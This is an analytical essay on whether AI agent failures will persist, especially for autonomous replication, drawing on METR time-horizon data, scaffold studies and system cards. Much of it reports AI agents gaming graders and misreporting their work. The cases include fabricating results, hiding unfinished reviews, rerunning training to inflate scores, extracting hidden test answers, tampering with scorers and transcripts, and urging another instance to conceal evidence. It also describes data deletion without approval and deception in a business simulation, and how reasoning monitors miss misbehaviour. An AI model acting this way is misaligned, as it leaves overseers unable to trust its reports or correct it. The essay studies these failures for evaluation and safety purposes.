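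A repair can also create new problems. For example, extra instructions lengthen the record and give the agent more to forget, and a large collection of special tools makes it harder to choose the right one. The weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, did not improve on four of the seven tasks. The repairs also did not transfer cleanly between models, so Yang and colleagues advise repeating the whole search for each new model.

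Their results fit METR's idea of a trade-off better than its idea of a spurious failure. Each improved scaffold was built for a single task, and the system had practised on examples of that task with known answers. When the team made the examples within two of the tasks more varied, average accuracy with the improved scaffolds fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. The study is good evidence that someone who knows exactly what an agent must do can remove many of its failures, but weaker evidence that general improvements would do the same on an unfamiliar task.

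A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that one package of scaffold changes raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 on 169 programming tasks. It also cites a result in which GPT-4o, the model in METR's study, solved 6.7% of the hard tasks on a research benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold and 21.5% with one built for the benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another.

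Some of these gaps have little to do with how an agent behaves. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with only minimal code connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full adapter. Such failures are very shallow, and an evaluator who overlooked the poor connection would badly underestimate the model.

Differences between well-built scaffolds are much smaller. When Sun and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, pass rates varied by 4.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. Changing the model within one scaffold made a difference of 16.8 points. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, also found that the scaffold had only a modest effect on the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.2's work. Switching to a decent scaffold seems to prevent many failures only when the one it replaces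 is poor.

Training may already have removed many of the habits that scaffolds used to correct. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the tasks on a programming benchmark with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines, and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% with the short scaffold. But a new model differs from an old one in knowledge and reasoning as well as habits, so a failure that disappears with the next model was not necessarily shallow. To show that a failure was shallow, somebody would have to remove it from the old model with a small amount of training.

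Studies also disagree about whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) summarises a study in which weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of five models in which the most capable one gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder tasks. Scaffolds may help weak models by preventing basic errors and strong ones by giving them more room to use their abilities.

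### From test tasks to servers and accounts

None of METR's 30 task families required GPT-4o to open an account, earn money or rent a server. The agent had no tool for clicking through web pages, so none of its 152 failures resembles GPT-4-delegate's failure on a hosting site in the pilot. METR designed the tasks to be easier than autonomous replication and called some of them "toy" problems. GPT-4o is also an old model, and scores on replication suites have risen since METR tested it.

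The scaffold studies have a similar gap, since Yang and colleagues used clean environments with clear measures of success. Parts of replication resemble their business tasks. Renting a server from one company and installing a model on it is much the same job each time, so a criminal could build a scaffold around that company's procedure. But Yang and colleagues' method needs many practice attempts and a reliable way to tell which ones worked. A cloud provider that suspects fraud can close the account after the first attempt, and it has no reason to explain what made it suspicious.

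## The case that some failures will last

Even if every failure were shallow, an agent could keep failing at long jobs, because it would have to avoid or repair every mistake in the same run. Failures may also last because agents can't reliably do everything they can sometimes do, and because of the way developers train them.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If any wrong step ruins the task, the agent's chance of success is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance, but on a task of 1,000 steps its chance also falls to about 37%.

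The agent could also reach 90% by repairing more of its slips rather than making fewer. If it still slips at one step in a hundred but notices and repairs nine slips out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, the same as if it slipped a tenth as often. That is a demanding target, since the model tested in *Failure as a Process* rarely spotted a failure while the run could still be saved.

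The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and independent, meaning that a slip at one step doesn't change the chance of a slip at another. Real runs break both assumptions. When GPT-4-delegate researched the wrong student in METR's pilot, the email it based on that research was wrong too. If slips cluster like this, more runs have none at all, so an agent with the same average slip rate succeeds more than 37% of the time. Uneven difficulty lowers the success rate. An agent that never fails at 99 of the steps but always fails at the hundredth still averages 99% per step, yet it never completes the task, and reducing careless slips at other steps would not change that.

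*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared success at different task lengths, using 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per unit of length fitted the results better than a straight-line decline or a sudden collapse. In the others, success collapsed at a critical length, and strong models were nearly perfect until they reached it. The kind of task seemed to affect the speed of decline almost as much as the model did. So compounding errors are a fair first approximation for many tasks, but a model's error rate varies with the kind of task.

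### The half-life model

The best-known version of the compounding argument uses METR's data on task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, that took people between a second and about 30 hours. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

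Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate on tasks of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The agent succeeds at 50% of tasks of length h, 25% of tasks of length 2h and 12.5% of tasks of length 3h. To find its 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8. This gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h.

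Ord's curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. (Ord gives 6.25% instead of 0.4%, but twelve hours is eight times an hour and a half, so the success rate should halve eight times.)

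The half-life model can be tested by comparing its predictions with METR's 80% horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h | 3 h 06 min |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, but much too high for the two later models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that Opus 4.5's 27 minutes was about the same as for older models, so its gains were mainly on longer tasks. The gap for Mythos Preview may be larger than the table shows, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

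Results for a single model are noisy. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite. The bottom of that range would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far above the measured 27. A later correction by METR (2026) also cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which could lower the prediction from 93 minutes to about 74. Some of the gap for Opus 4.5 may therefore be noise. But all three models fall short of the prediction, so estimates based on a 50% horizon and a constant failure rate will probably overstate what an agent can do dependably.

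### Replies to Ord

The main reply came from Hamilton (2026), who let the failure rate change over the course of a task. In his model the success rate can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that survives the early part will probably survive the rest. Hamilton found k below 1 for every language model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This reassured him because it suggested that agents overcome problems as they go instead of accumulating errors. But he found no relation between k and a model's size. Larger models failed less overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

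In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this analysis in February 2026 and gave up the constant hazard rate. He put k at about 0.6 for most agents and saw little change in it as models improved. At that value, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is closer to 27 minutes than his first prediction was, but still too high.

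A caveat in Ord's 2025 paper complicates Hamilton's reply. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging over them makes the failure rate appear to fall as the agent works, even if it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks. If it had a single constant failure rate, it would then succeed at about 4% of ten-hour tasks. It actually succeeds at 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

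*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a preprint separate from *Failure as a Process*, shows mathematically that curves like METR's cannot establish that failure rates fall within a task. Repeated runs of the same task can provide some evidence. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a one-hour task succeeds. A higher chance for the two runs means the failure rate rises within tasks, and a lower chance means it falls.

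In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. For five leading models in the older data release, the rate appeared to rise, while in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data, including that a long task behaves like a shorter one carried on for more time. If it does not, the same result could just mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it. Zhao also says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. It is too early to say that agents get worse as they go, but METR's curves alone no longer give much support to Hamilton's reassurance.

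### Succeeding sometimes and succeeding usually

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance at every task, or that it always does half of them and never does the rest. METR found something in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Zhao also cites an analysis in which every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

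A low 80% horizon can come from tasks the agent always fails, as well as from carelessness. Trying again helps only with tasks the agent sometimes completes. For the others, somebody has to find out what is stopping the agent, and the obstacle may be different for each task.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's graph requires only 50% success and so does not address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. He points out that METR has no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether progress at those levels will continue. In response to the same concern, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects trends at higher levels of reliability to follow those at 50% and 80%, since those two are similar.

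That expectation about the trend is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the present level. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the available data about equally well. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell such curves apart where failures are very rare.

The gap between the 50% and 90% horizons could also widen for a while. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% horizon will be years to decades but the 90% horizon only hours or days.

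However, an agent may not need to be reliable to replicate. If it makes five attempts to copy itself before someone shuts it down, and each has a 30% chance of success, it leaves 1.5 copies on average. If each copy does the same, the number of copies grows even though most attempts fail. This holds only if the agent can try again after a failure, so reliability matters most at steps that it can't repeat.

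### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The checker might be a set of software tests or the known answer to a maths problem. An agent earns the same reward whether it tested its program carefully or submitted it untested and got lucky, and sometimes it can earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker. This training improves an agent's ability to pass checks but does not necessarily teach it to judge its own work when there is no checker.

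Some parts of replication are easy to check, such as whether a model copied to a server responds to a test prompt. It is harder for an agent to tell whether a provider has become suspicious, or whether a plan for earning money is worth pursuing for another week. An agent running a business, even a simulated one, may find out only much later that a decision was bad.

There is some evidence of this weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes an update in which METR added tasks requiring judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and maths but is harder to apply where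 success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm.

These results fit the argument about training, but they don't show that training is the cause, because the tasks may just be harder. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding both for passing the checker but only the second for correctly predicting whether it would pass. If the second copy then judged its own work more accurately on unfamiliar tasks, the experiment would show that the usual reward was the cause and that rewarding correct predictions helps.

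Longer training tasks could also help, even if the checker assesses only the final result. On a 5-step task, an agent that makes a mistake at 1% of steps passes 95% of the time if it repairs none of them and 99.5% if it repairs nine in ten. On a 100-step task, the figures are 37% and 90%, so catching mistakes raises the reward far more. Longer attempts take more computing power, though, and each may produce only one pass-or-fail result. Someone also has to build a checker that recognises good work, which is hardest for tasks that need judgement.

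Agents have apparently learned some of this already. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, than on tidier tasks of the same length. But they improved on the messier tasks at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau.

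### Lasting so far and lasting in principle

Claiming that a failure will last in principle requires a reason why further training or better software could not remove it. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the failure has survived several generations of models so far.

The 80% horizon shows how easily the two can be confused, because it grew slowly in 2025 and then quickly in 2026. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it did not even double, while the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold. An observer at the end of 2025 could have concluded that models were learning to do harder tasks without becoming much more dependable. By 20 April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and in May METR added Mythos Preview at just over three hours. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos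 Preview, the 80% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 50% horizon at least sixteenfold, though the comparison is approximate because METR changed its suite in between. The median forecast among experts in the institute's survey had been 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

Progress may be slower on real work than on METR's test tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's own research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a reason to doubt that METR's pace applies elsewhere, but a few months of slow growth don't establish a limit.

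The steadiness of k is better evidence that something has lasted, although its meaning is now in doubt. But if k stays at 0.6 while the 50% horizon keeps doubling, any particular task will eventually become routine, even though agents will always be less dependable on the longest tasks they can sometimes do. The 80% horizon would double at the same pace as the 50% horizon and trail it by about 2.7 doublings. That is 19 months if each doubling takes seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, or 11 months if it takes four. The 99% horizon would trail by about ten doublings, or roughly six years at the slower pace and three and a half at the faster one.

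A failure would last in principle only if the error rate stopped falling at some level above zero, or if training no longer helped on some kind of task. Because errors compound, any remaining error rate makes failure likely on a long enough task, but compounding sets no lower limit on that rate. METR's curves show no such limit, though one could easily go undetected at the high levels of reliability that nobody has measured.

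They also mostly concern software. When METR (2026) applied the same method to tasks in which an agent operates a computer by sight, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of about 10 to 24 minutes on these tasks.

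## Claiming success that was not achieved

When an agent falsely claims success, it loses the chance to repair its mistake, and people don't learn that they need to step in. The error can also ruin later steps. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it has a working copy on a new server may stop paying for the old one. More capable models should be better at recognizing when they have failed, but the evidence on whether they report those failures is much less encouraging.

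### Four ways to report a server that does not work

Suppose an agent must rent a server, install an open language model on it and confirm that the model answers a test prompt. The agent reports that the model is running, but it isn't. This could have at least four causes, and making the agent more capable would help with some more than others.

The agent may have invented the result by writing down a plausible server reply without ever sending the test prompt. The agents in METR's 2023 pilot recorded results they had not obtained, and newer models sometimes still do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model that July, edited a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When challenged, the model found that its script had assigned the expected answer instead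 of computing it. Greater ability should reduce inventions that come from confusion, because the agent can check its own record to see whether it sent the prompt, but it will not necessarily reduce claims that the agent knows are false, like Sol's.

The agent may instead have misread an output as success. The installer printed "finished" above a warning that the model did not fit in memory, and the agent considered only the first line. This is mainly a failure of knowledge and reasoning, so it should shrink most directly as models improve. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, provides some evidence of this. Agents had to estimate physical properties with a simulator that lacked some of the relevant physics. At default settings, most agents confidently reported wrong values, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 reported correct ones. The Claude 5.5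 models needed long reasoning to get them right, and older and open-weight models got them wrong even with it. Some agents diagnosed the problem but still failed to restrict their estimates to data that the simulator could fit.

A third possibility is that the agent stopped without checking its work. It copied the model's files, saw no error and reported success, but the transfer had been cut short. METR's annotators called a similar habit "early return" in GPT-4o's runs. Even a much weaker model could send the copy a test prompt, so whether an agent does so depends more on what its training rewarded and what its scaffold requires than on how capable it is.

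Finally, the agent may have knowingly satisfied the grader instead of doing the task. The model would not fit on the server, so the agent wrote a short program that returned stock replies, expecting the evaluator to send a prompt and look for a sensible answer. A more capable model has less need to cheat on a task it can do, but it is also better at working out how a check operates and building something that passes. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested agents on making a small image-recognition network train faster. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in both performance and specification gaming, but the test compared only three models, with five runs each.

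The final report could be identical in all four cases. A reader needs the transcript to tell them apart, and sometimes can't do so even with it.

### Unfinished work presented as finished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of agents that stop early. The researchers asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files, for example to check a billing program for security problems or to vet a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted within the models' limits on text length, nothing was broken, and nobody pressed the agents to hide anything. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had decided what to review.

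The team then compared each report with a record of what the agent had opened. The standard was lenient, since reading a single line unique to a file counted as opening it. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose that files were left unopened.

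Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports within either the Claude or the GPT family. Their counts also allow a comparison between all runs and the incomplete ones:

| Model | Opened every file | Misleading, share of all runs | Misleading, share of incomplete runs |
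|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 56% | 95% |

Sol gave a misleading report in 56% of its runs and Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, in 75%. Nearly all of the difference is because Sol finished the work more often. When the two models left work unfinished, they gave misleading reports about equally often. If this pattern holds more widely, false success claims will become rarer on tasks that models learn to complete and stay common on tasks at the edge of their ability, which currently include autonomous replication.

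These models belong to the same generation, so the comparison shows the effect of capability within a family, not a trend over time. The rates also depend on the tasks. The team designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each report was misleading, though it worked from a mechanical list of the files the agent had opened.

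Adding more agents did not fix the reporting. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, the team either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them increased the number of complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the report hid the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. An agent that delegates setting up a server would face a similar problem, since it would have to trust the subagent's report or check the server itself.

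Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, both about training. A grader may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing claim, so that it rewards the claim and may even penalise an honest admission of failure. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished them, and so never learned the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. The study tested neither explanation. OpenAI's account of o3, a 2025 model that made false claims about its own actions, provides some support for the first. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

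OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training's effect is unknown because nobody ran the same test on a version of the models without it. A possible reason for the weak transfer is that an impossible task presents an obstacle that the agent has to mention or hide, while a tedious review can be left incomplete just because the agent never opened some of the files.

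### Research agents that report work they never did

Agents write longer and more detailed claims when they do research. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write 15 papers each on research directions that scientists had proposed from their own work. The agents had no time limit, and when one ended its session, the team restarted it, up to five times, so it could assess and improve its paper.

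None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims of work the agent had never done, mismatches between the paper and its code, and numbers that contradicted the agent's own logs. Lee and colleagues also found that agents were lenient when verifying their own work, so telling an agent to check again does little to fix this if the same agent decides what is good enough.

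All 21 papers that passed the integrity check came from three agents. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, along with 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. The difference between the two OpenAI models may reflect progress between generations, or it may arise because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have graded work like its own more leniently. The check was also strict. A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, and a number copied from the wrong log by mistake still counted against integrity.

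*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a similar finding from a benchmark in which coding agents fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also notes that nearly all such verdicts come from expert review or a single model acting as judge, and that no known study has compared them claim by claim with blinded human labels. The 114 failures are good evidence that the papers were unreliable, but they are a poor measure of how many agents were dishonest.

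### Epoch's 3,000 GPU-hours

A test by the research organisation Epoch AI shows more clearly what agents knew when they exaggerated. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which an agent had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model and use it to beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch then compared the improvement with that from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

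Sol's method did best, achieving 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of real time and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

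Both agents nevertheless reported better scores. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to get a high score. If the scores of such runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, although nothing has improved. Epoch excluded the gains that came from these reruns.

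The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their techniques at length without making clear that these were ineffective, borrowed or both. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups contained little that was directly untrue, so a reviewer checking for false sentences could have approved them.

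This seems to be a clear case of knowingly satisfying a grader. Owen and Bye think it is probably reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, but they leave open how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour. A model can write in its reasoning that reruns inflate a score, then treat the inflated score as a finding many steps later.

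Newer models did not report their work more openly. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its account did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. These are two single cases from an evaluation that used one target paper, so they show that the problem persists in current models but not how common it is.

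### One model, three time horizons

If agents sometimes pass a task without doing it, any measurement that counts passes is unreliable. METR's time horizons are the most widely used evidence that agent failures are becoming less common, and in June 2026 cheating made them nearly unusable for one model.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

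The 50% horizon then depended on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, because Sol might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding those runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the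 review did not change its conclusions.

The trend depends heavily on how cheating is scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That would suggest progress had paused. If cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is at least 24 times as long, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

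Whether gaming counts as success may have mattered less for earlier models. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours by the standard method and 13 hours if gaming counts, only 2.3 times as long. The article is marked as AI-generated, so these figures need confirming. If they are right, comparisons among older models are safer than any that include Sol.

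Sol's result makes a falling failure rate weaker evidence that agents fail less, though it does not refute the earlier growth in horizons that METR measured on other models. Suppose an agent fails 40 tasks out of 100 without cheating, and its successor cheats on 20 of those 40. If reviewers catch every case, the failure rate stays at 40%. If they catch only half, it drops to 30%, although the new agent has not completed any more tasks without cheating. A claim that failures are shrinking therefore needs a stated rule for cheating and equally careful review of old and new models. False successes should also be reported separately from failures that the agent admitted.

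A fall in detected cheating would also be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and shared incidents of it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The concern has some basis, since the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another instance of the model to conceal evidence.

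An agent can cheat at a replication task and still succeed. Extracting a hidden answer is useless outside a test, but an agent that breaks a rule by exploiting a billing error to get a free server has still obtained the server. An evaluator who automatically marks that run as a failure would underestimate the risk.

### What the system cards measure

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both now use system cards to report whether their models describe their own work honestly, but they measure this in different ways.

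OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. To measure this, OpenAI took past conversations with an older model, had the new model write a new final turn, and used an automated judge to label the results. It then compared them with turns the old model produced in the same way. OpenAI used a loose threshold for a significant change and did not correct for testing many categories at once, so this one result is modest evidence of a trend.

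The result was less favourable in the simulation of OpenAI's own coding work, where Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. OpenAI linked this partly to the model's greater persistence. It also reported that Sol had sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, but said that the rates were low. Most overclaiming falls into a milder category, so the increase in strongly objectionable actions does not show that false success claims became more common in coding work. It does mean that the 30% improvement in chat may not carry over to agents.

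OpenAI also tested whether a second model could spot misbehaviour by reading only Sol's reasoning. On impossible coding tasks and tasks with unreliable tools, the second model caught less misbehaviour by Sol than by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. Sol more often treated the fault as temporary or planned to be open about it, then presented unverified work as complete in its final answer. These cases are hard to classify because Sol's reasoning contains no decision to mislead.

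Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", according to Smyth and colleagues, and the card for Opus 5 acknowledges that it can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. For a comparison across generations, the most useful published numbers come from tasks that cannot be done honestly, so that any apparent success is a hack. *Reward Hacking*, part of an unofficial digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

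| Impossible task | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problem | Neutral | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problem | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less in every condition, and telling it not to hack was much more effective. Opus 4.6 hacked more often on computer-use tasks when told not to. But with neutral instructions, Mythos Preview still faked solutions to more than a third of the coding problems, a high rate for a model that could be working unsupervised. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of a later card, also describes clear gains in honesty over Opus 4.7, especially in agentic work.

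The developers' own numbers mostly improve from one generation to the next, but they do not form one series because each company chooses its tests and revises them between models. Some tests also leave little room for further improvement. In the same digest, *Section 4a* records a score of 10 out of 10 for Mythos Preview's honesty in agentic coding under one set of instructions. Yet the later Claude 5 models gave misleading reports in 59% to 83% of the reviews they left incomplete. Impossible tasks mainly test whether a model will knowingly fake a result, so they provide little evidence about whether it will admit to skipping tedious work.

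### Checking the account and the server

The obvious remedy is to check the result directly. An evaluator can look up the bank balance or send the server a prompt. This should expose an agent that invented the result, misread an output or stopped too soon, because such an agent has not prepared for the check. A scaffold could also run the check before accepting the agent's answer, and return the outcome to the agent while it still has budget to fix the problem.

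Checks work less well against an agent that is trying to pass them. The program with stock replies would pass a check that only tests whether the server responds. So would a program that forwarded each prompt to a commercial model elsewhere. The evaluator could ask for several unpredictable answers and compare them with those of the model that should be there, then cut the server's outside connections and ask again. Each extra test makes faking harder, until installing the model is less work than faking it.

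An agent may also be able to tamper with the check itself. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers built an agent to exploit the software that scores benchmarks. It scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. Evaluators use automatic checks like these to avoid trusting the agent's own reports. The checks are much safer on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. For example, a real bank's ledger is safer than a balance stored in a file on the test machine.

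Even a correct balance does not show how the agent got the money. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business test, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, above the previous record of $5,478. The blog post *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) links the model's stronger drive to win with price collusion, deception and false claims. Dishonest income still counts in a test of whether an agent can fund itself, because it can pay for servers. But outside a simulation, customers can demand refunds and a payment company can reverse transfers or freeze the account, so a balance checked on the day of a sale may include money that will be gone a week later. A single balance can also reflect luck, so the evaluator should repeat the test and count every attempt.

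Some claims have no outcome to check. If an agent reports that it searched a server for security holes and found none, the server looks the same whether or not the agent searched it. The evaluator has to compare the report with the transcript, as Smyth and colleagues did, but agents can fake transcripts too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of altering them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A transcript is trustworthy only if it comes from software that the agent cannot modify.

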